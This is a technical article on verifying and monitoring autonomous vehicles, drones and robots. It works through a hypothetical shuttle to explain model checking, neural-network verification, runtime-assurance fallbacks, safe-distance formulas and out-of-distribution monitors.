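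Baras and colleagues' method, integrated data-driven and model-based systems engineering (IDDMBSE), is meant to support the whole process with software. Engineers describe the system and its requirements in SysML, a standard graphical language for system design, and three tools work from that description. PERFECT converts it into robot software and runs simulations, and TRADES-X compares possible designs. VERITAS combines proofs, simulation results and runtime monitors, and a design has to pass all three kinds of check.

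The demonstrations involve ground robots. In one, the engineers had to choose sensors from 13 options, which gives 2¹³ = 8,192 possible combinations. Calculations with simple models reduced these to 92, none of which was worse than another design on every criterion. Further selection left seven to simulate. This greatly reduces the amount of simulation, but it depends on the simple models being right, because errors in them can rule out a good combination before it is simulated.

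Another demonstration showed why engineers should test a plan even when calculations show that it meets its requirements. A solver planned routes for three robots from formal descriptions of their missions. When the robots carried out the plan, VERITAS gave robots 1 and 3 positive robustness scores of 0.199 and 0.999, but robot 2 scored −0.04, which meant it had slightly violated its specification. The solver had relied on simplified equations of motion, and the violation was found only by checking the actual run.

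IDDMBSE shows that engineers can connect learned and engineered components to the same requirements. The demonstrations don't compare this approach with a conventional process, so they don't show whether it produces safer robots or takes less work. The new demonstrations also use the same simulated test range. Baras and colleagues say the chief limitation is the link between the SysML model and the robot software, which is brittle and ties users to one vendor's tools. They plan to rebuild the link on a newer version of SysML.

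### Four ways to combine the parts

Designers have several options for where to put the boundary between learning and engineering.

| Arrangement | What engineers can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Learned perception with engineered planning | The planner's rules and the object list it receives | The planner never sees details missing from the list |
| Learned planner with a separate checker | Each proposed trajectory, before the vehicle follows it | The checker may rely on the same faulty perception |
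| End-to-end model beside an engineered stack | The engineered stack, and disagreements between the two | Both may fail in the same conditions |
| Learned models with explicit intermediate outputs | Objects, lanes and predictions that the model reports | The model may not base its trajectory on what it reports |

The open-source autopilots Apollo and Autoware use the arrangement in the top row. Since 2024, Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, has described its design as a compound AI system. The system combines several learned components with intermediate steps that engineers choose, instead of using one network trained to do everything.

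Waymo's published design combines a separate checker with explicit intermediate outputs. Sifakis and Harel named the company in 2023 as a developer of end-to-end solutions, but Waymo has since rejected that label in its own accounts. According to Waymo, the parts of its foundation model exchange learned numerical codes, which preserve detail and let training adjust the whole system together. The model also outputs descriptions of objects and a map of the road, which engineers and other programs can examine. Waymo says in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that it has replaced many small models with fewer, larger ones, and that a separate validation layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law.

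Waymo calls this layer independent, but it is unclear how independent it is. The 2026 account describes it as "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning, so it is more than a set of fixed rules. The 2025 account says that the foundation model produces both the trajectories and signals for validating them. If the layer relies heavily on those signals, it could also miss a pedestrian whom the model misses. Waymo could clarify this by publishing how often the layer rejects trajectories and which sensor data it receives directly.

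In January 2026, NVIDIA announced a version of the two-stack arrangement for driver assistance in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. An end-to-end model drives while a conventional safety stack runs in parallel. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) studies a similar idea in simulation, using a learned driving model, TransFuser++, and a safety layer that exchange information. When the safety layer has verified an obstacle's position, it can pass this to the planner, which then looks for another route.

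The driving tests in that study used a parked obstacle on an otherwise empty road in clear daylight. These conditions were reasonable for isolating the effect of deliberately introduced faults, but they differ greatly from those on the shuttle's street. The lidar in the tests also took only two measurements a second, and at 10 m/s the shuttle would travel 5 m between them.

Two stacks provide less protection than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. Suppose the shuttle's learned stack misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and its engineered stack misses one in 100. If the misses were independent, both stacks would miss the same person once in 100,000 encounters. But suppose half of the learned stack's misses happen in low sun, and the engineered stack also misses half of those people. Both stacks would then miss the same person at least once in 4,000 encounters, which is at least 25 times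 as often. Giving the stacks different sensors would probably help more than giving them different software.

### Measured comparisons

*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) compares planners while keeping the perception the same. It uses UniAD, an end-to-end model that reports the objects it detects, so researchers can pass its detections to a different planner. The paper tested sixteen textbook planners this way in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator, and nine of them drove better than UniAD's own learned planner. In one example, the learned planner kept going and hit an obstacle after four seconds, scoring 1 out of 100.

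This is good evidence that noisy, learned perception does not rule out engineered planning. But seven of the textbook planners did not beat the learned one, and UniAD is a single model that others have since improved on.

The same study measured how far each planner's path was from the human driver's in recorded drives. The best textbook planner had an error of 0.735 m, compared with 0.947 m for UniAD's planner. This comparison deserves much less weight because the test was not closed-loop. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) cites work in which simple networks given only the car's own motion achieved errors comparable to those of sophisticated systems.

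Other closed-loop results are mixed. *RAD-LAD* (2026) notes that many leading learned planners struggle to match the reliability of PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner. However, the benchmark gave PDM-Closed the true positions of objects and a detailed map, and the planner's fixed design limits it in rare situations. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* reports state-of-the-art results for a camera-only end-to-end system on Bench2Drive, a benchmark that uses the CARLA simulator.

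In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) gave four end-to-end systems the kind of critical tests that had earlier exposed faults in Apollo and three other modular autopilots. All four end-to-end systems had safety problems, including collisions, traffic violations and departures from the road. One of them, MILE, waited safely at a merge when the approaching car was 7.5 m away and merged safely when the car was 12.5 m away. At 10 m, MILE pulled out and crashed unless the road just ahead was blocked. Apollo had also failed between two distances at which it was safe, so this kind of fault can occur in both modular and end-to-end autopilots.

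The tests also only partly support the common claim that end-to-end systems behave unpredictably. MILE gave the same result in all five runs of every merging test, while InterFuser, another of the four, produced collisions, a safe merge and a safe wait in five runs of one test. InterFuser also passed nearly all the traffic-light tests, but Li and colleagues found on closer inspection that it drove through red lights. The critical tests had missed this fault because they concentrated on the moment of deciding whether to cross before the light changed. An ordinary test would have revealed it at once.

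These results don't allow a fair ranking of the two architectures. The modular autopilots received other vehicles' positions from the simulator, while end-to-end systems have to interpret sensor data and can fail by misreading it. The systems also differ in age, training data and development effort. Isolating the effect of architecture would require building a hybrid and an end-to-end system with the same sensors and data, then running both on the same routes with their complete perception. None of these studies did that, so it is still unknown how much performance a developer gives up for a system that is easier to analyse.

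## Proving what can be proved about the parts

The invented shuttle's stopping distance of 15 m is a simple example of something an engineer can prove. For a speed *v*, a braking delay *t* and a deceleration *a*, the distance is

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

The stopping distance grows with speed *v* and delay *t* and shrinks with harder braking *a*, so it is at most 15 m as long as *v* is at most 10 m/s, *t* at most 0.5 seconds and *a* at least 5 m/s². The argument covers every combination of values within those limits, which no number of simulated runs could do.

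Few parts of the shuttle fit into one formula. For the rest, engineers mainly use model checking, which suits the logic of a control program, and reachability analysis, which suits physical movement.

### Model checking and reachability analysis

A model checker is a program that explores everything a simplified model of a system can do. Suppose the shuttle's control program has three modes (driving, braking and waiting), and ten times a second the perception network reports whether someone is on the crossing. A ten-second encounter contains 100 reports, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10³⁰. The model checker can cover them all by examining each state only once, because two sequences that lead to the same state have the same possible futures.

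Suppose the rule is that the shuttle must not move off while someone is on the crossing. If the program returns to driving after a single report of an empty crossing, the checker soon finds a violation and outputs the sequence of events that led to it, in which the network misses the woman in one frame while she is still crossing. The engineer uses this sequence to find the fault, then changes the program to wait for ten empty reports in a row. The new model still has only about two dozen states. The checker will now find a violation only if the network misses the woman ten times in a row, so avoiding this becomes a requirement for the network.

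As with test coverage, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of objects in the model. Engineers keep it manageable by leaving out detail, so a proof about the model may not hold for the machine.

Reachability analysis works with ranges of values instead of separate states. If the shuttle's speed is between 9 and 10 m/s, its delay between 0.3 and 0.5 seconds, and its deceleration between 5 and 6 m/s², it stops somewhere between about 9.5 and 15 m ahead. A person standing 16 m away is therefore safe. For more complicated movements, the tools usually compute a somewhat larger region that is certain to contain the true one. The shuttle is safe if no pedestrian is in this larger region. A pedestrian inside it may be in real danger, or may only be in the area added by the approximation.

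Both methods prove things about a model. In *A Continuous-Time Model of an Autonomous Aerial Vehicle*, Ireland, Hoffmann and colleagues (2016) examined how much a simplified model loses. Their example was a small four-rotor drone that searches a laboratory for three objects and carries them to a drop site, with faults occurring at random. They ran many detailed simulations of its flight and compared the results with those from PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, on a much simpler model. The simulated mission times and failure probabilities agreed with the bounds from PRISM.

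This is reassuring about the simplification, but the same researchers built both models, so the comparison could not reveal anything that both left out. Baras and colleagues describe a "fidelity gap" between verified models and the software that finally runs on the robot. The shuttle's proof has a similar gap. On ice, its assumption about deceleration is false, so the proof is still valid but no longer applies.

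### Contracts and relative verification

Engineers have no formula for the network's share of the half-second delay, but they can divide the delay between two contracts. The perception contract guarantees a report within 0.3 seconds of a person stepping into the road, if the person is in view and within 20 m. The brake contract guarantees full deceleration within 0.2 seconds of the report. If both contracts hold, the shuttle stops within 15 m. This is an example of the relative verification that Sifakis and Harel propose.

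Track tests can establish the brake contract. The perception contract is harder to establish, even for a network with a known error rate. At ten frames a second, the network has three chances to report the person in time. If it misses her in 10% of frames, the probability that it misses her in all three depends on how the misses are correlated. The probability is 0.1³ = 0.001 if the misses are independent, and 0.1 if they are fully correlated, so that one miss is always followed by another. In low sun, where one miss is followed by another 80% of the time, it is 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.064.

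The proof would therefore fail to cover one, 100 or 64 out of 1,000 people who step out. It is equally valid in all three cases, but far less useful in the last two. Testing on separate still images would not distinguish the cases either, because the miss rate per frame is always 10%. The developer has to test whole encounters and count how often the report comes late. To show with 95% confidence that this happens less than once in 1,000 encounters, the developer needs about 3,000 independent encounters without a late report.

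A late report does not always cause a collision. Each extra tenth of a second adds 1 m to the stopping distance, so the engineer can prove that the shuttle stops within 16 m if the report comes within 0.4 seconds, within 17 m if it comes within 0.5, and so on. The engineer can then combine these results with measured reporting times to work out how often the shuttle would stop within any given distance, which is more informative than a single contract that either holds or fails.

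Engineers can also derive the contract from the rest of the system instead of guessing it. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) does this for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. It starts from the worst case, in which the perception network may return any estimate, and generates the assumptions about the network that the rest of the system needs to stay safe. The same approach could show the shuttle's developer which misses would break the proof, so that training can focus on those. Missing a woman once when she is 40 m away, for example, is probably harmless.

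### Proofs about neural networks

Engineers can also prove some properties of a network itself. Many networks consist of simple units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. For any fixed pattern of positive and negative inputs to these units, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to analyse. But 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ such patterns, which is too many to check one by one.

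Modern verifiers avoid checking most of these patterns by combining rough bounds with splitting. Consider a tiny network that computes

*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

for *x* between −1 and 1, and suppose the aim is to prove that *y* never exceeds 1. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the rough bound on *y* is 2, which is inconclusive. The verifier then splits the range at zero. When *x* is positive, the second unit outputs zero and *y* is at most 1, and when *x* is negative, the same is true of the first unit. Both halves satisfy the property, so the proof is complete. Real verifiers use tighter bounds and may need a great many splits.

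The standard example is ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of ACAS X, the collision-avoidance system in the stress tests described earlier. Researchers represented its decisions with 45 small neural networks of 300 ReLUs each. Each network takes five numbers describing the situation, such as the distance between the two aircraft, and scores five possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

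In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks with a program called Reluplex. One was that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. An engineer can write this down exactly, because "straight ahead" and "approaching" are ranges of the input numbers. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and some never finished.

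*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools each settled all 186 combinations of network and property, within a limit of 116 seconds per combination. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. A counterexample is an input for which a network breaks the property. Whether two aircraft would then collide also depends on the sensors, on how the aircraft move and on later advisories.

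The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94%) in the main part of the competition. Nearly a third of those problems concerned two tiny text classifiers, so the percentage is a poor guide to any particular network. The results for vision networks are more relevant to driving.

| Network | Property | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters | Small changes to pixels do not change the label | 18 | 0 | 0 |
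| Indoor object classifiers | A tiny camera movement does not change the label | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| A reduced version of the object detector YOLO | The network still detects the object after small changes to pixels | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Two small vision transformers | Small changes to pixels do not change the label | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with simplified weights | Changes to pixels do not change the label | 0 | 36 | 9 |

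A 2023 review, *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, had already noted that the networks and properties were growing every year. VGG16 is large by the standards of this field, so size is no longer the only obstacle, but the properties are still very modest. In the indoor test, for example, "a tiny camera movement" can mean a hundredth of a millimetre. The detector in the table processes 52-by-52-pixel images, and its designers replaced most of the original YOLO with a much smaller network to make verification easier.

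Verifiers can also be wrong. The organisers counted 94 of NeuralSAT's answers as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, along with 58 of nnenum's and one of the winner's. False proofs are hard to catch because the organisers usually don't know the right answer, and accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. Another verifier, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, of which the winner could prove only 123. ACT may be better at these problems, but the test's designers had removed most of those with known counterexamples, and they warn that the test may not expose faulty verifiers.

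Rounding can also make a proof unreliable. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Because of this rounding, a network can give slightly different outputs on different hardware. If the shuttle's developer proves a property with almost no margin, the network could still violate it on the shuttle's computer.

Ladner and colleagues sensibly propose, as a long-term goal, requiring verifiers to output proofs that can be checked separately. Such proofs would also help with tools whose code is hard to review. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems with no recorded errors, and its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

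### Why nobody can prove that a network detects every pedestrian

To verify a network, an engineer has to define a set of inputs and say what the output must be for each of them. For ACAS Xu, both are ranges of numbers. For the requirement that a network detect every pedestrian, the inputs would be all images that contain a pedestrian. Nobody can write a formula that identifies those images from their pixel values, which is why the network is needed in the first place.

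The competition's detector problems avoid this difficulty by starting from a particular image with a known object. The verifier then proves that the network still detects the object when the pixel values change slightly, which rules out some failures from camera noise. But if a woman in the image opens an umbrella, thousands of pixels change by large amounts, and the new image is far outside the range the proof covers.

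Researchers get round this problem mainly by replacing the camera with a generative model, or by replacing both the camera and the network with a table of measured error rates. Much of this work concerns TaxiNet, an experimental network from Boeing. TaxiNet uses images from a camera on an aircraft to estimate the aircraft's distance from the taxiway centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A controller then steers the aircraft back towards the line.

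### Replacing the camera with a generative model

A generative model can simulate a camera. In 2022, Katz, Corso and colleagues trained one on taxiway images and connected it to a network that steers an aircraft. The combined network takes only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error, and two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings. A verifier can analyse every combination of these inputs within a stated range, which it could not do for every possible image.

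The 2026 competition included 60 problems based on this network. In each, the verifier had to show that the steering command stays close to a linear formula throughout a small region of positions. Nine tools settled all 60 problems, proving 59 and finding a counterexample to one. Engineers can then use the linear formulas in place of the network to analyse how the aircraft moves. These proofs do not by themselves show that the aircraft stays on the taxiway.

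In another set of problems, closer to the shuttle's, one network generates an image of a vehicle at a requested distance and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier has to show that the estimate is within a margin of the requested distance. α,β-CROWN proved this in eight of 21 cases, found counterexamples in 12 and left one unresolved. A counterexample could mean that the second network gave a wrong estimate for an accurate image, or that the first generated an image with the vehicle at the wrong distance.

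This ambiguity is the weak point of the approach, because the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator cannot produce images of wet tarmac at dusk, the proof does not cover those conditions. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) therefore tests its generated images against real examples kept out of training. It runs the perception network on both and compares the estimated positions with the true ones. The paper covers taxiing and emergency braking with a front-facing camera, but it describes the braking problem as still open, so the method is not yet mature for the function the shuttle needs most.

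### Replacing perception with measured error rates

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) built a simple model of the aircraft and its controller that leaves out the images. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images, counted how often it confused one position or heading with another, and used the counts to set the probabilities in the model. The size of the model does not depend on the size of the network, so the same approach would work with a far larger network.

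The model divides the aircraft's distance from the centreline into five bands and its heading into three (left, straight and right). *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses the same division and gives the width of each distance band as 3.2 m and of each heading band as about 23 degrees. The industrial partner supplied two safety properties: the aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centreline, and its heading within 35 degrees of it. PRISM calculated the probability of breaking each property within a given number of steps.

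The published figures show how an accident can develop in the model. When the aircraft is heading straight, the network reports "left" for 30% of images, and the controller responds by turning right. The probability of this wrong turn is about 0.27 when position errors are included. The aircraft is then to the right of the line and heading right. The probability that another network error causes a second right turn, taking the heading past the limit, is about 0.037. An aircraft that starts perfectly aligned therefore has about a 1% chance (0.27 × 0.037) of breaking the heading limit within two steps.

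The 1% is useful for comparing designs, but it is not an estimate for a real aircraft, because in this coarse model a single turn changes the heading by a whole band. Păsăreanu and colleagues added a guard that examines the network's internal values and rejects images the network is likely to get wrong. The guard accepted 82% of the images, and the network's accuracy on heading rose from 70% to 76%. With the new error rates, the chance of breaking the heading limit in two steps falls to about 0.4%.

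The analysis assumes that the mix of images stays the same in service and that the test images are independent samples from that mix. The model also treats each error as independent of earlier ones, so the chance of a wrong reading depends only on the aircraft's current position and heading. The shuttle example had the same problem with consecutive misses. If glare caused the first wrong reading and persisted, a second would be much more likely than the model assumes, and the 1% could rise towards 27%.

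The guard's figures have the same weakness. If the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and after ten rejections in a row it gives up. If rejections are independent, the probability of ten in a row is 0.18¹⁰, or about 4 in 100 million. But a dirty lens can affect every image, so the system might give up almost every time.

Limited data adds uncertainty to the error rates. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the results, but could do so for only four steps within a two-hour limit. Without the intervals, the calculation for 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses the other assumption, that the images stay the same. It builds a similar model from sample runs, derives a safety guarantee, and then checks whether the guarantee is valid for the setting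 where the system will work.

Sampling whole runs avoids having to assume that errors are independent from one frame to the next. *SAVER* (2024) applies this method to TaxiNet with noisy images. The aircraft starts 5 m from the centreline, and the requirement is that after 100 m of taxiing it is within 1 m of the line with a probability of at least 90%. To estimate the distribution of final positions to within *ε*, with a probability *β* of being wrong, the tester needs

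*n* ≥ ln(2/*β*) / (2*ε*²)

independent runs. For *ε* = 0.1 and *β* = 0.001, that is 381 runs. The aircraft failed the requirement. This number of runs is quite manageable, but an error margin of ten percentage points is far too wide for a claim about rare accidents. Reducing the margin to 0.001 would take about 3.8 million runs.

### Can anyone formally verify a whole autonomous system?

Sifakis and Harel argue that simulation and testing are the only realistic way to validate a whole autonomous system. By a whole system they mean a changing number of vehicles, people and other agents that interact in surroundings nobody can fully describe. Their reasons are the complexity of these interactions and the lack of adequate ways to model them.

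In *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry have a more ambitious goal. They want strong assurances, proved where possible, that AI-based systems meet mathematically stated requirements. They would start with a requirement for the whole system, derive from it what the learned component must do, and model the system's surroundings using probabilities and data.

The two sides mostly have different properties in mind, as the shuttle shows.

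| Property | What formal methods can provide | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle stops within 15 m of a person it reports in time | A proof | Speed, brakes and the perception contract |
| Its network still detects a person in a given image after slight changes to the pixels | Often a proof | A correct verifier and the computer's arithmetic |
| It hits fewer than a stated share of people who step out | A calculated probability | Representative error rates and the right correlations |
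| It is safe in the town's traffic | No proof so far | A model of the town that nobody has |

Sifakis and Harel's claim concerns the last row, and they seem to be right about it. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry aim for results like the one in the third row, in which a whole system meets a precise requirement in a stated model of its surroundings. The TaxiNet work shows that such results are possible, at least for a single aircraft on a taxiway. Sifakis has also contributed to this side of the argument with a theorem, proved with Bozga, that covers any number of vehicles, assuming each has an accurate picture of its surroundings.

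Simulation also needs a good model of the surroundings, so the lack of one is a problem for both methods. Simulation can include the real perception software and much more detail. Formal analysis usually has to simplify both, but it covers every case in its model. Some tools offered for verification only search for counterexamples. Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that VerifAI, from Seshia's research group, can find counterexamples to a system's safety but cannot guarantee that there are none.

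It is reasonable to be optimistic about proofs for individual parts and sceptical of any claim to have verified a whole vehicle. A developer who publishes a proof should also publish how often each of its assumptions fails in tests. For the shuttle in low sun, the developer would report both the 15 m stopping distance and that it does not apply to 64 in every 1,000 people.

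## Monitoring the system in operation and handing over to a fallback

The proof of the hypothetical shuttle's stopping distance does not apply on ice, and no test before the shuttle enters service can show which mornings will be icy. An onboard system therefore has to check for such conditions and respond to them while the shuttle is driving.

Safety engineers traditionally list possible hazards at the design stage and, for each one, build in ways to detect it, contain it and recover from it. Sifakis and Harel accept this approach for risks that are easy to identify, such as the failure of a motor. They consider it impractical for autonomous systems in general, because the hazards and their combinations are too numerous. One classification they cite includes 176 types of hazard for autonomous vehicles alone.

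However, many hazards lead to the same few dangerous states. The shuttle may be approaching a mattress in the road too fast because its network misclassified the mattress as a shadow, because the planner has a bug, or because the planner's computer has frozen. A monitor that measures the shuttle's speed and the distance ahead can detect the danger in all three cases without identifying the cause. This is the main reason for moving some assurance from design time to operation.

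### Passing control to the fallback and back

In runtime assurance, a trusted monitor watches an untrusted controller and can replace its output. For the shuttle, one cycle would go as follows:

1. The untrusted controller, here a learned planner, proposes a command, such as keeping to 10 m/s.
2. The trusted monitor compares the shuttle's speed with the distance to the nearest object ahead.
3. If the distance is sufficient, a switch passes the planner's command to the motor and brakes. Otherwise, the switch selects the fallback's command.
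4. The trusted fallback brakes in a straight line until the shuttle stands still.
5. Once the danger has passed and the planner's commands are acceptable again, the monitor tells the switch to return control to the planner.

Engineers can treat the planner as a black box, but they have to build the monitor and the fallback from explicit models and validate them. The fallback can be much simpler than the planner because, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out, it only has to maintain or recover safety.

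The design goes back to the Simplex architecture, which *Synergistic Simplex* credits to Lui Sha, one of its own authors. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) write in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that engineers originally used Simplex to try out new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems, with a simple controller as a backup. Accounts differ on what happens after the backup takes over. Sifakis and Harel describe Simplex as shutting the system down, and runtime assurance as an extension that keeps a minimal service going. Nesti and colleagues describe a Simplex monitor that can also return control to the complex controller.

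Aviation has a standard for this architecture, ASTM F3269. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), covered only unmanned aircraft. The current one, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), may also apply to aspects of crewed aircraft. It offers runtime assurance as an alternative to the usual design-time evidence for components such as neural networks, but warns designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed controller.

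The standard calls the limits of the safe states "predefined bounds", and the runtime assurance system has failed if the aircraft leaves them. The fallback takes over when the aircraft crosses a trigger threshold inside these bounds. The protection covers only states where the monitor can detect the problem and a fallback can deal with it. If the shuttle's monitor works on wet roads but engineers have validated the braking only on dry ones, wet roads are not covered.

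One of the standard's examples is a system that keeps F-16 fighters from flying into the ground. The pilot is the untrusted controller and flies nearly all the time, but when impact is imminent, an autopilot takes over, steers the aircraft clear of the terrain and gives back control.

### Switching while the fallback can still help

Runtime assurance works only if the system switches to the fallback while the fallback can still keep it safe. If a monitor first detects a mattress 8 m ahead of a shuttle travelling at 10 m/s, the detection is correct but comes too late for a safe handover.

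One way to meet this condition is to calculate repeatedly what would happen if the fallback took over now. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, define the safe states of an aircraft in this way. Let *x* be the present state, such as position and speed, and let *φ*(*θ*, *x*) be the state that the fallback would reach after *θ* seconds. The safety margin is

*H*(*x*) = min { min over 0 ≤ *θ* ≤ *T* of *h*(*φ*(*θ*, *x*)), *h*_b(*φ*(*T*, *x*)) }

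Here *h* is the margin to the nearest limit, which is negative once the aircraft has crossed it, and *T* is the length of time ahead that the calculation covers. The function *h*_b is zero or positive if the fallback can maintain the final state, such as level flight, indefinitely. If *H*(*x*) is at least zero, the fallback would stay within every limit on the way and end in a safe state. For the shuttle, the limit is the obstacle and the final state is standing still.

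For cars, responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) gives a ready-made formula. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed RSS at Mobileye as a mathematical reading of the legal duty of care. They argue that no car can guarantee never to be in a crash, because other drivers can always hit it, but that it can guarantee never to cause one. The shortest safe distance behind another vehicle travelling in the same direction is

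*d* = max { 0, *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*) }

where

- *d* is the distance from the front of the following vehicle to the back of the one ahead
- *v* is the speed of the following vehicle and *u* the speed of the one ahead
- *ρ* is the follower's response time
- *a* is the greatest acceleration the follower might apply during that time
- *b* is the least deceleration the follower will apply afterwards
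- *B* is the greatest deceleration the vehicle ahead might apply.

The first two terms give the distance the follower covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last term subtracts the distance the vehicle ahead covers while braking to a stop.

Suppose the shuttle approaches a stationary obstacle at 10 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a possible acceleration of 2 m/s² and a deceleration of 5 m/s². Since *u* is zero, the safe distance is

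5 + 0.25 + 12.1 = 17.35 m

This is more than the shuttle's stopping distance of 15 m, which is calculated for a steady 10 m/s until the brakes take effect. An untrusted planner might be accelerating the shuttle when the monitor intervenes. After accelerating at 2 m/s² for half a second, the shuttle would be travelling at 11 m/s. The acceleration adds 0.25 m to the distance covered before braking and 2.1 m to the braking distance. A trusted speed limiter set to 10 m/s would bring the total back to 15 m.

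A monitor that runs ten times a second needs a further margin. If the distance is just sufficient at one check, the shuttle can travel another metre at 10 m/s before the next, so the threshold should be at least 18.35 m. If the shuttle may also accelerate between checks, the response time is effectively 0.6 seconds and the formula gives 18.9 m. A threshold of 19 m would cover both cases. ASTM likewise requires designers to account for every delay from sensor input to the end of the recovery.

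The formula's reliability depends on the accuracy of its parameters. On ice that cuts the shuttle's deceleration to 2 m/s², the safe distance rises to 35.5 m, so the monitor has to measure the grip or assume a low value. The deceleration of the vehicle ahead is also uncertain. If a car in front of the shuttle is travelling at 10 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s², the shuttle needs a gap of 11.1 m. If the car might stop instantly, the shuttle needs 17.35 m, the same gap as for a wall.

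Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and want regulators to set the parameters. They prove that a car which starts at a safe distance, and brakes as required whenever the distance becomes unsafe, never hits the car ahead if that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than *B*. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the distance rules for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars driving towards each other.

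Too much caution makes a monitor less useful. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain that a Simplex design can give the main controller only as much freedom as its fallback's proven range allows. They propose offering several fallbacks and calculating the safe region during operation to suit the circumstances. In their path-tracking tests, the design maintained safety when they introduced faults.

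### What experiments have measured

Three works from 2026 ran the same tasks with and without a safety layer. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* simulated drones moving into formation, and *Aero-VPA* used a learned controller to fly a drone to a series of waypoints. *Synergistic Simplex* used a simulated car whose learned driving model did not respond to a parked obstacle.

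| Test | Without the safety layer | With the safety layer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone formation | Collisions in all 720 runs | No collisions in those runs | Formation took 14–23% longer |
| One drone mission | 13 of 72 flights succeeded | 39 of 72 succeeded | About seven interventions per mission across the whole benchmark |
| Car with an obstacle in its lane | 10 of 10 runs ended in a collision | None did | The car stopped and did not finish |
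| Car with an obstacle in the next lane | No collisions, and all 10 runs finished | No collisions | 9 of 10 runs ended in a needless stop |

In the third test, the car's monitor prevented every collision but also stopped the car in nine of ten runs where nothing was in its way. When the researchers let the monitor use lane positions, needless stops fell to three. This is the clearest measurement in these studies of the trade-off between preventing collisions and avoiding needless stops. However, ten runs are very few, and even ten without a collision are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence.

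Singletary and colleagues tested their method on a modified F-16 in 14 scenarios over five flights. The pilot tried to exceed limits on altitude, acceleration and permitted airspace, and the software kept the aircraft within all of them. Fourteen successes would still allow a failure rate of up to 19%, even if the scenarios were a random sample. The limits also suited the method, because the software can check them from the aircraft's own position and motion. The shuttle's monitor has to detect objects in the street, which is harder.

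Researchers could make such results easier to compare by reporting the same few measures. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) reports the number of near-collisions between small drones, the share of decisions that the filter changes, and the share for which no available action meets the safety constraint. Developers should also report the share of interventions that were unnecessary. In simulation, they can find this fairly easily by rerunning each scenario with the monitor switched off and counting how often nothing bad happens.

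### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A distance check does not work if the sensors miss the obstacle. Some monitors therefore check whether a network's input resembles its training data. One method runs several separately trained networks and raises an alarm when they disagree, since training does not ensure that they agree on unfamiliar images. Another compares the values inside a network with those that the training images produced.

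How well such monitors perform in tests depends heavily on the inputs that testers choose. A monitor that recognises fog every time may miss a person in a carnival costume. The guard that Păsăreanu and colleagues added to TaxiNet gives a rough idea of performance, although it is designed to detect images the network is likely to misread, whether or not they are unfamiliar. Their figures imply that about 30 of every 100 heading readings were wrong, and that the guard rejected about 10 of those and about 8 of the 70 correct ones, so it missed about two-thirds of the errors.

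False alarms are a serious problem because unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the shuttle's images is unfamiliar, and that its monitor flags 95% of those and 1% of the ordinary ones. In a million images, or about 28 hours of driving, the monitor raises 95 genuine alarms and 9,999 false ones, which is one false alarm every ten seconds. Waiting for three alarms in a row would remove most of the false ones if they were independent, but at 10 m/s the shuttle would travel another 2 m before reacting.

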